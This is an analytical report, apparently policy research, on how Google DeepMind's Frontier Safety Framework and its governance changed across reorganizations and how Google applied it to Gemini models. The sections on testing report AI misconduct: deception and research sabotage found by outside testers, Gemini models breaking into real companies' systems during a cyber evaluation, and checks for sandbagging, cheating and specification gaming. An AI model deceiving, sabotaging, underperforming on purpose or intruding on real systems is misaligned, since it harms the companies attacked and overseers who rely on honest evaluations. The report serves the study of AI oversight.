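### After the move

By early December, three months after the transfer, there was still no detailed public account of its effects. Google has published a safety report on Gemini 4, a model it had not yet released when Hassabis stepped down. The report includes CBRN assessments, which shows that the testing continued for the new generation of models. But it provides little evidence about the effect of the new reporting line, because the team may have done much of the work before it moved.

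The lack of accounts from staff does not mean that the move went well. In early November, The Washington Post reported that many employees at the London laboratory had signed, as a condition of employment, non-disparagement agreements that bar them from criticizing the company. According to The A.V. Club, the agreements still apply after employees leave. One employee told the Post that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms from AI (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the agreements, and some compared them to George Orwell's *1984*.

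Google told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the agreements against people who had left. It is also unclear whether Google could legally enforce them. The employees complained that a clause can intimidate people even if a court would never uphold it. Someone deciding whether to describe a dispute over a safety test would still have to consider the contract they signed, despite the spokesperson's assurance.

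The Post reported on the laboratory's staff in general, and the summaries do not include the number of King's team members who had signed. But Google has started removing the clause from new contracts and not from old ones. Only people who joined the team before September can compare its work before and after that month, and they are more likely to have the old contract.

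## Who led safety work, who wrote the framework and who decides under it

Few staff have described Google's reorganizations in public, but Google has put names on many of its safety documents, and outsiders can compare those names over time. Mostly the same people led the first two versions of the framework. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google no longer credited the writers or named the councils that review its decisions. That was almost a year before it moved the AI responsibility team. The researchers who explained their 2026 resignations at length, Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori, cited military contracts rather than the framework.

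### The names on each version

| Version | Signed the announcement | Developed the text | Led the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Anca Dragan, Helen King, Allan Dafoe | Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah, Celine Smith, Seb Farquhar, Seb Krier, Dave Orr, Max Poletto, Claudia van der Salm | Dafoe, King, Tom Lue, Nicklas Lundblad, Demis Hassabis, Dragan, Shane Legg |
| 2.0 | No signers | Ho, Smith, van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart, Shah | Dafoe, Dragan, Andy Song, Hassabis, Four Flynn, Jennifer Beroshi, King, Lundblad, Lue |
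| 3.0 | Flynn, King, Dragan | No credits | No credits |
| 3.1 | No new signers | No credits | No credits |

Four of the five people who developed version 2.0 had also developed version 1.0, and the fifth, Barnhart, had contributed to it. Six of the nine leaders of version 2.0 had also led version 1.0. Google DeepMind thanked 26 other contributors in version 1.0 and 33 in version 2.0. Of the 41 people credited in version 1.0, 26 are credited again in version 2.0.

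Google moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind between the two versions of the framework, but the core group of authors stayed the same. If a reorganization had handed the framework to a new group, the credits would probably show it.

The closest match between a new contributor and a new rule is Flynn, the laboratory's head of security. Flynn is not credited in version 1.0 but was among the leaders of version 2.0, in which Google first recommended a security level for each misuse threshold. Flynn may have pushed for those levels, but Google more likely brought Flynn in because it had already decided to write about security. It had said in version 1.0 that it would later match its thresholds to security levels.

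The list of outside advisers also grew as the framework covered more subjects. Google thanked only METR in version 1.0, but seven organizations in version 2.0, which added deceptive alignment. They included Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which study how models might deceive or work against their developers. GovAI also gave input on version 2.0, so its researcher's later praise for version 3.1 came from an institute that had advised Google on the framework.

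Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, is listed as a contributor to both versions of the framework. This suggests that Google's policy division had some part in the framework from the start, before it took over King's team in 2026. The extent of its involvement is unclear because the lists are alphabetical and do not describe what anyone did. A senior executive could be listed for approving a draft.

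Hassabis led both versions of the framework. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the laboratory since August 2026, is not credited in either, and no public record shows that he helped write them, though he may know the framework well from developing Gemini under it. The next version will be the first that Google writes without Hassabis in charge of the laboratory.

### What a byline can and cannot prove

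People who sign a document are willing to answer for it publicly at the time, and its subject is usually part of their job. Readers can't tell from the signatures who wrote a particular clause, who objected to it, or whom the signers reported to.

Bylines are an unreliable guide to who worked on the framework. Shah was one of its main authors, and Google credited Shah with developing the first two versions, but Shah signed none of the announcements. Shah's name is missing from version 3.0, but Shah had not left and was still leading the AGI Safety and Alignment team in July 2026.

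Google announced version 3.1 by adding two short paragraphs to the post that Flynn and colleagues had signed seven months earlier. Their names now appear above a description of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), but Google has not said whether any of them worked on that change, so the byline may credit them with work they didn't do.

Dragan and colleagues wrote that the Frontier Safety Team had coordinated the work on version 1.0 across different parts of the company, but the full credits do not show which team each person was on or how much they wrote.

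Google has not explained why it dropped the credits in version 3.0. The change in format may explain it. The first two versions read somewhat like research papers, which normally include acknowledgements, while version 3.0 has a cover page and looks like a company policy. Outsiders can no longer tell from the public documents whether Ho, Smith and the others still write the framework.

The safety post for Gemini 4 Argon, a model that Google released in October 2026, shows the problem. Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher, signed the post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). King and Flynn, who signed the version 3.0 announcement with Dragan, did not sign it.

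King's absence from the post's signers is consistent with the transfer of the AI responsibility team to global affairs about five weeks earlier. If King no longer spoke for the laboratory, Google might have left a post about a model's safety to people who still worked there. But a post about one model is a different kind of document from a framework, and Google could have chosen signers to match the post's two subjects, safety and security. Whether King signs the next version of the framework would be better evidence, because King signed two earlier framework announcements. The post's two signatures also do not establish that Popa took over Flynn's job.

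The post appeared on Google's company blog, whereas Google DeepMind had announced the framework on its own website. This difference is not a sign of the reorganization either, because Richardson and King (2026) published *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* on the company blog in February 2026, seven months before the transfer. Trust and Safety and King's team were therefore already presenting their work together by then.

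### The leaders of safety work since 2023

The framework's credits begin in May 2024, so they do not show who led AGI safety work in the year of the merger. Since then, Dragan has been the most constant public figure.

| Person | Credit in the framework | Latest dated evidence of a role | Dated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Led 1.0, contributed to 2.0 | Head of the AGI Safety Council (2025) | No longer among the framework's leaders by February 2025 |
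| Anca Dragan | Led 1.0 and 2.0, signed 1.0 and 3.0 | Signed the Gemini 4 Argon post (October 2026) | Took charge of the AI Safety and Alignment organization in early 2024 |
| Rohin Shah | Developed 1.0 and 2.0 | Leader of the AGI Safety and Alignment team (July 2026) | The team had four leaders in August 2024 |
| Helen King | Led 1.0 and 2.0, signed 1.0 and 3.0 | Vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind (February 2026) | Team moved to global affairs in September 2026 |
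| Four Flynn | Led 2.0, signed 3.0 | Signed the version 3.0 announcement (September 2025) | First credited in February 2025 |

Legg's move from leader to contributor may have been a change of task rather than a loss of influence. In their 2025 post on a responsible path to AGI, Dragan, Shah and colleagues described Legg as the head of the AGI Safety Council, which Google assigned to periodically review how the company carried out version 2.0. Legg may therefore have stepped back from directing the text to check how Google used it. That would be sensible, since people who write a rule are poorly placed to judge whether it is working, but no public source confirms that this was the reason.

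Dragan, who led the research side of the framework, was still signing safety posts two months after Hassabis handed over the laboratory. Those signatures do not show how much say Dragan has over releases or who Dragan now reports to.

King's tenure is also long, but King's current position is less clear because the team has left the laboratory and the title King held in February no longer fits it. The public record on Flynn ends in September 2025, but that does not indicate that Flynn left or lost the job.

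### Which bodies review Google's decisions

Google has named the bodies that review decisions under the framework only in version 2.0.

| Version | Who approves the response to a warning? | Who approves a safety case? | Who checks whether Google follows the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2.0 | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | The AGI Safety Council |
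| 3.0 | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| 3.1 | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

Version 2.0 already left Google room to choose who would give approval. It named the three councils only as examples and joined them with "and/or", so any one of them, or another body, could approve a response plan. It did not say which body would approve a safety case, so the general wording in version 3.0 removed little detail on that point.

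The AGI Safety Council's review was a greater loss because it was the only task in any version that Google assigned to a single named body. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced it with a requirement to assess at least once a year whether the company was following the framework. This is firmer about timing than the earlier "periodically", which could mean every three years. But outsiders no longer know who reads the assessment, and Google does not promise to publish it.

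Google also changed the approver of safety cases from a "body" to a "function". A body normally has members who meet and can disagree, while a function could be a committee, a department or one executive. Google may not have meant anything by the change, but under the new wording one person could approve a release without breaking the framework's rules.

Google DeepMind added a governance section to version 3.1 of the framework without restoring the names it had dropped. It wrote that responsibilities were "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but didn't say who holds them.

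The general wording in version 3.1 may have spared Google a revision in 2026. Two of the three councils belonged to the laboratory, and King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. If version 3.1 had still named that council, outsiders could have asked in September whether it continued to review warnings after King's team left.

Google did not necessarily remove the names to avoid such questions. It removed them about ten months before Hassabis stepped down, and no public evidence suggests that it was already planning the transfer. Another possible explanation is that Google was writing partly for regulators and wanted wording that would stay accurate if it renamed a committee. The passage of version 3.0 that describes the yearly assessment also refers to managing "systemic risk", a central term in the European Union's AI Act.

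### "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind"

The GovAI researcher who reviewed version 3.1 noticed that its text refers to "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind". Google had already made this change in version 3.0, and it was smaller than it seems, so it is weak evidence of an early move toward the reorganization, in which the laboratory lost a safety team to the parent company.

Google DeepMind's name appears only once in the body of version 1.0 of the framework, in a remark about tests it was already running for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. It appears three times in version 2.0, each time in the name of a council. Google deleted the councils from version 3.0, which also removed the laboratory's name. The new wording is therefore mostly a side effect of the change in how Google describes its reviewers.

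Google had also presented the framework as a company document from the beginning. Version 1.0 described it as a complement to "Google's existing suite of AI responsibility and safety practices", and the governance rules in version 2.0 cover "Google models". Shah's account of how many people across the company had to agree to the text also suggests that the framework was a company document.

Version 3.1 goes slightly further. Its definition of internal deployment covers use by any Google employee, so the rules for high-risk internal use clearly apply outside the laboratory. This makes sense because staff in many Google divisions use Gemini. It also means that testers who were moved out of the laboratory remained within the organization the framework covers.

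The wording therefore suggests that Google saw the framework as a company-wide policy well before September 2026. The wording is weak evidence that Google was planning to move the testers. If Google had written the text with the transfer in mind, it might have given global affairs a role in testing or approving models, but it did not.

### Researchers who left

Turner's resignation in June is the best-documented departure of a safety researcher. While still at the laboratory, Turner publicly criticized the Pentagon deal, writing "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk.

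After leaving, Turner published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which gives a long account of the attempt to stop the deal, including a lunch with Jeff Dean. Turner had also written a proposal, in personal time, for red lines and oversight in government AI contracts, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. Turner complains that "My Framework", meaning this proposal and not the Frontier Safety Framework, went unevaluated.

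One of Turner's objections does involve a subject the framework covers. According to the post that Fortune quoted, Google had agreed to change its safety filters for the government and could not veto how the government used its models. The framework includes such filters among its deployment mitigations. If a Gemini model had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons and Google then loosened its filters for a military customer, Google would have to approve the remaining risk internally, because version 3.1 counts any release outside Google as an external deployment. The framework allows Google to consider a deployment's scope, so it could argue that a small, closely controlled deployment is less risky than a public one. However, Turner objected to the uses the contract permitted rather than to how Google applied these rules.

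Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October 2026. In an interview with Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In a letter to colleagues, she also called the race to deploy AI agents in current society "a terrible idea". She was not a safety researcher, and neither objection concerned capability thresholds or release decisions. Biddle contrasts her with researchers elsewhere who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity.

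Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework do not credit Turner, Liguori or any of the 13 prominent leavers listed in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), who include Dean, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the value of stock in competitors that had not yet gone public.

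Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, the laboratory hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for each one who left. Anthropic took 25 percent of those who left in the previous 12 months, more than any other company. This share does not show that people left because of safety concerns, because Anthropic is known for its safety work but also offered the prospect of valuable stock. The published figures also do not separate safety researchers from other staff.

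The public record therefore shows no one blaming the framework for their resignation. This is only modest evidence that the framework's authors were content. Fifteen people credited in version 1.0 are not credited in version 2.0. Some may have left the company without explaining why, and others may have moved to different work.

### Limits on speaking publicly

Former employees who wanted to criticize the framework might also have had reason to keep quiet, because many of the laboratory's contracts contain a non-disparagement clause. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), two researchers resigned in October over military work, and colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts for the same lifelong clause. The A.V. Club reports that staff have begun petitioning managers to remove it.

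A non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism that a confidentiality clause, which protects secrets, would allow. For example, a former tester might say that Google published a safety report late and left out important tests. Anyone could check that claim, so the tester would reveal no secret, but might still break a promise not to criticize the company. The clause is especially relevant to the framework because outsiders need people who can tell them whether a public document fairly describes the work behind it.

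British law limits such clauses. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger. A former employee who thinks Google approved a weak safety case might qualify, but would have to show a reasonable belief that the disclosure met the legal test. Going to a newspaper is harder to justify than going to a regulator. Someone with a more general complaint, such as that managers ignored the testers' advice on a harmless model, would probably have less protection.

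The clause has not stopped everyone from speaking publicly. Liguori gave a long interview the week she resigned, and Turner named senior executives. But both objected to a contract the press had already covered. A tester who objected to an unpublished result would also face confidentiality duties.

Google also restricts what its researchers publish. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, and much safety testing is meant to find such weaknesses. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Its safety staff kept publishing, including a long summary of their work in July 2026, but readers cannot tell from the published papers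 which results the review held back.

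## How Google applied the framework to Gemini models

Google published more safety information about Gemini 3 Pro than it initially did about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still more about Gemini 4 Argon, the first major model it released after moving the AI responsibility team. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that neither reached a CCL.

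| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" model | 18 November 2025 | Announced 30 September 2026, for selected cyber defenders |
| Framework version in force | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Safety document | Short model card, 16 April 2025 | Framework report, November 2025 | Safety and security report, October 2026 |
| Days after first release | 22 | 12 or fewer | Probably 13 |

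The last figure assumes that Google published the Argon report together with the post by Dragan and Popa, which is dated 13 October. The report gives only the month.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to all Gemini app users within days of its experimental release, before publishing any safety results. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April 2025 that Google had tested the model but had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. A model card describes a model's purpose, limits and test results. Google published a short one on 16 April and added detail later that month.

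According to the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company planned to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. The series reached general availability on 17 June, twelve weeks after the first release. The card also describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, so the public was using the company's strongest system well before the detailed report was due.

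On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google and other developers had made these commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to be open about how they applied their safety frameworks and how outsiders, including governments, were involved in their assessments. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers.

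Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

That answer addresses whether anyone had tested the model, but the complaint was mainly about when the public could read the results. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, so Google could argue that it had kept them. Still, a promise of openness means little if a company can delay publishing results by calling a public release experimental. Version 2.0 of the framework had a similar gap. Version 3.0 closed it for internal approval but not for publication.

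Google (2025) told the OECD in April that it releases models in stages, starting with internal tests, then moving to trusted testers and then to a small share of users. It called this gradual approach "a critical risk mitigation". That safety argument doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro well, since Google gave the experimental version to the general public almost at once.

In the same submission, Google described how outside groups, including subject experts and a government body, had tested Gemini 1.5, an older model. The testers designed their own methods, and some worked full-time while others worked one or two days a week. Google sent their results to its internal teams and governance groups, and did not promise to publish them.

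Google also told the OECD that it still tests models for the ability to spread copies of themselves, although it had removed the autonomy threshold from the framework two months earlier.

### What Google found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind ran its full set of early warning evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro and published the results by domain, with summaries of outside testers' findings.

| Domain | Google's own tests | Outside tests |
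|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally usable answers, but too little new or complete detail to help the relevant actors significantly | Chemical and biological: saved time for trained users, little or negative value for others. Radiological and nuclear: "moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four grades |
| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 more realistic ones | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks, weaker at hard ones |
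| Manipulation | More effective than flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts |
| Machine learning research | Well below the alert threshold | Better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, but inconsistent at complex sabotage |
| Misalignment | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances |

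Only the cyber result reached an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, each of which tests one skill that an attacker would need. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, but it found an unintended shortcut in two of them. Google counted those two because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them as intended.

The scoring method also makes it harder to miss a dangerous ability. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has about a 10 percent chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts, but about an 87 percent chance within 200. Scores are therefore comparable only between models that had similar numbers of attempts.

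Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, so the old test could no longer measure how far the model was from the CCL. Google had prepared for this by commissioning harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and it relied on their preliminary results to conclude that the model was still below the CCL.

To test for manipulation, Google recruited 610 people through an online platform. Some talked with a chatbot about an assigned topic, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured whether their opinions had changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no evidence that this made it more effective. Signing a petition or making a small donation has much lower stakes than the decisions that the CCL concerns.

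To assess progress in AI research, Google tested the model on five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning problems that take a skilled engineer several hours. The model did roughly twice as well as its predecessors on two of them. Google reasoned that a model with a low overall score was unlikely to be speeding up AI research much. This evidence is indirect, because the CCL depends on whether people have actually used the model to accelerate progress.

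### A changed standard for CBRN

The CBRN result is the clearest case of a framework revision affecting how Google classified its models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning, reached the CBRN alert threshold under version 2.0. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but later decided that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, released later, did not reach even the alert threshold. Google attributed this to version 3.0, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

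Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a DNA cloning test and about the same on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, so it was not generally weaker in biology. The different classification is probably due more to the new standard than to weaker capabilities.

Google had some evidence for the new standard. Outside testers had also found little benefit for people without training, and Google considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. In the trial, novices did physical laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. This comes closer to the real risk than a written test, because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. But the trial tested an older model. Google could also have reported Gemini 3 Pro's result under the old threshold, which would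 have let readers separate the two effects.

The change had little immediate effect on safeguards because Google said it would keep its CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution. It could matter more later, when a model is so close to the CCL that the definition determines whether Google must write a safety case.

### How much the outside tests add

The outside testers' most worrying result concerned deception. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behavior in real tasks, but they considered severe harm very unlikely because Gemini 3 Pro was too poor at stealth and situational awareness. That argument is reasonable for a model that solved one stealth challenge in four, but it will not work for a model that is good at both stealth and situational awareness. Google would need evidence about that model's tendencies or its safeguards.

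Google chose the outside groups for their expertise and let them use their own methods. The groups tested an earlier version of the model, which Google judged similar enough to the final one. Google's launch post named a few testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but the framework report does not attribute findings to specific groups. Readers also have to rely on Google's statement that the groups' results agreed with its own.

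The Gemini 3 Pro report went well beyond the first documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not become the standard for every release. In July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed only Gemini 3 Pro under the heading for safety reports, and said it summarized its results in model cards. One such card covers the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports that the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. Google therefore disclosed the main cyber result for Gemini 3.1 Pro without publishing a report comparable to the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

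### Break-ins during testing

In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. Irregular had designed the tests around a fictional company, but human error let models reach real systems that they could mistake for part of the exercise. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that no damage resulted. Google made sure the companies knew about the break-ins and worked with Irregular to change its procedures.

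OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular described all of them as one issue and said it had told the developers in late July. Google was the last of the four to disclose, confirming the break-ins on 18 September after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the few AI laboratories that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

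TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of keeping the break-ins quiet "for months". That is accurate if Google knew in May. If it learned of them only from Irregular's notice, it was silent for at least seven weeks, which is still long compared with the other developers' silence.

Google said it did not consider the behavior misalignment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its own models' behavior was misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Both judgments could be right if Gemini stopped when it recognized its mistake and Anthropic's models did not. But outsiders would need the test records to check this, and Google has an interest in describing the incidents as a supplier's error.

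Hassabis handed over the laboratory and King's team moved to global affairs between Irregular's notice and Google's confirmation. These changes might have delayed the disclosure, but there is no evidence that they did, and the framework sets no deadline for telling the public about an accident during testing.

### The restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon

Twelve days after confirming the break-ins, Google announced its next flagship model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that was "rolling out soon". AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for now.

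Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. They received the model without its usual cyber guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Developers, businesses and consumers would get it later, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026).

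Giving defenders a head start makes sense if a model is good at finding software flaws. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Defenders who find such a flaw first can fix it before attackers have a similar tool. But the version without guardrails is also the most useful one to an attacker, so the arrangement's safety depends heavily on whom Google admits and how well they protect their accounts.

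The restriction does not prove that Argon reached the cyber CCL, because Google can limit a release as a precaution. It is some evidence against the fear that Kavukcuoglu would put launch dates ahead of safety, because Google kept its new flagship from most customers at first despite pressure to catch up with its rivals.

The staged launch also meant that Argon's first users had the model before Google published its safety report, an issue also raised in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. Google has a better case for the delay this time because Argon went first to a small group of vetted specialists, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went to anyone with the app. A fair comparison would count from the day each model became available to the public, which would make Argon's delay shorter than 13 days.

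### The October safety report

Google's report on Argon is more than 90 pages long, several times the length of its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The first 12 pages introduce the report and describe general safeguards and access for defenders, so the difference in length slightly overstates the growth in framework results. The assessments of CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation take up 34 pages, and each has a section on independent outside testing.

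For CBRN, Google also examined whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them. The Gemini 3 Pro report did not address this possibility in its CBRN assessment. If a model could answer 80 percent of the questions but deliberately answered only 40 percent, Google might place it below a threshold it had reached.

Another eight pages deal with the safeguards against misuse. Google assessed how much harmful use the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals.

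In AI research, Google reported that Argon had not significantly accelerated the research process as a whole, which suggests that it was below the CCL for accelerating AI progress. Google also reported that people remained involved even though some parts of the work were becoming automated. This suggests that Argon could not yet replace a whole research team, as the other CCL requires. The assessment improved on the one for Gemini 3 Pro by looking at actual research instead of relying on five benchmark tasks.

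These findings appear in a chapter called "Loss of Control". In version 3.1, Google DeepMind called the corresponding section "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment". Misalignment describes a model's aims, while loss of control is an outcome that also depends on the model's abilities and on how people use it. A misaligned model may therefore be too weak to threaten anyone's control.

In the chapter, Google assessed Argon against the framework's CCLs and TCL, then considered the overall risk of losing control and listed the assumptions behind its judgment. In a separate alignment assessment, it looked for cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose. Google therefore examined how Argon tends to behave as well as what it can do, whereas its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro had concentrated on capability tests, with outside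 testers supplying much of the evidence about deception.

The new heading probably stems more from regulation than from the transfer of King's team. "Loss of control" is one of four systemic risks that developers should assess under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The other three are CBRN, cyber offense and harmful manipulation, which match the remaining domains in Google's report.

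### Disclosure after September 2026

Google publicly disclosed more about its flagship models after September 2026. The Argon report is longer than its predecessor and covers more kinds of evidence, and Google published it within about a month of announcing the model. This is evidence against the prediction that moving risk testers into a policy division would quickly lead Google to publish less.

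It is weak evidence about the longer-term effect, though, because much of the testing may predate the transfer. The additions in version 3.1 would also have given Google more to report even if King's team had not moved.

Google also has a stronger reason to document a flagship well, because it attracts more attention than other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a precedent, because Google gave it a model card after writing a full report on Gemini 3 Pro. If the new structure weakens disclosure, the first signs might appear in smaller releases, where a missing report would cause less controversy.

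A longer report can also come with weaker testing. If Google published 90 pages on its next model but gave testers half as much time with it, readers might not notice that the tests had become less thorough.

Tests that Google does not control offer a partial check. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the private testing firm Gray Swan, lists results dated 18 November 2026 for Gemini 4 Neon, another model in the Gemini 4 family. A single attempt to get around its safeguards succeeded 5.7 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological weapons. The chemical figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 percent. These numbers measure safeguards rather than the quality of Google's internal review, and the gap between the companies may be older than the reorganization. But Gray Swan has run the same two tests on 54 models, so it can track whether safeguards improve or worsen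 between releases, regardless of how much Google publishes.

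## Whether revisions followed reorganizations or outside events

Only version 1.0 of the framework's four versions came within 90 days after a reorganization with a known date, and chance would produce about one such match. The versions' timing and wording fit outside events better. Google published versions 1.0 and 2.0 each in the week before an international AI summit, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain wording that closely follows new rules in the European Union and California.

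### The combined timeline

| Date | Event | Kind | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind merge | Reorganization | 393 days before 1.0 |
| 27 October 2023 | UK government announces AI companies' safety policies, including Google DeepMind's | Outside event | 203 days before 1.0 |
| Early 2024 | Google DeepMind forms the AI Safety and Alignment organization | Reorganization | A few months before 1.0 |
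| 18 April 2024 | Pichai moves Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind | Reorganization | 29 days before 1.0 |
| 17 May 2024 | Version 1.0 | Framework | – |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit | Outside event | 4 days after 1.0 |
| 17 October 2024 | Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Reorganization | 110 days before 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 | Framework | 263 days after 1.0 |
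| 4 February 2025 | Google revises its AI Principles | Company policy | Same day as 2.0 |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris summit opens | Outside event | 6 days after 2.0 |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside event | 74 days before 3.0 |
| 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 | Framework | 230 days after 2.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Outside event | 7 days after 3.0 |
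| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Outside event | 106 days before 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Version 3.1 | Framework | 207 days after 3.0 |
| 5 August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu takes over Google DeepMind | Reorganization | 110 days after 3.1 |
| Early September 2026 | AI responsibility team moves to global affairs | Reorganization | About 140 days after 3.1 |

No reorganization of safety staff has a known date between October 2024 and August 2026. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework came 340 and 547 days after the Gemini app team's transfer, the last dated move before them. Work on the framework spread to more teams in those years, but too gradually for anyone outside Google to link it to a particular revision.

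The intervals between versions are fairly regular, averaging 233 days. A team that routinely revised its rules every seven to nine months would produce the same pattern without any outside trigger. Three intervals are too few to show that Google follows such a routine.

Version 3.1 was still the latest when Rijo wrote about it on 23 September 2026. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model against TCLs, which only version 3.1 defines. There was no public sign of a newer version by early December. If Google kept to its earlier intervals, the next version would appear between 10 November 2026 and 5 January 2027. A release in that period would follow the reorganization by a few months, but it would also be on schedule.

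### How easily chance produces a match

Three reorganizations between April 2023 and April 2026 have exact dates: the merger, Pichai's April 2024 memo and the transfer of the Gemini app team. The 90-day periods after them do not overlap, so together they cover 270 days. There are 1,094 days from the merger to version 3.1, counting both ends. A random day in that period therefore has about a 25 percent chance (270 / 1,094) of falling within 90 days after one of these reorganizations.

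Four versions published on random days would produce one match on average (4 × 0.25), which is also the actual number. The chance of at least one match is about 68 percent (1 − 0.75⁴), so finding none would have been mildly surprising.

Other reasonable choices give similar results. The AI Safety and Alignment organization has no exact founding date, but placing it at the end of January 2024 raises the expected number of matches to about 1.3. Extending the limit from 90 to 120 days adds version 2.0 as a second match. However, the three periods then cover 33 percent of all days, and random dates would produce two or more matches about 40 percent of the time.

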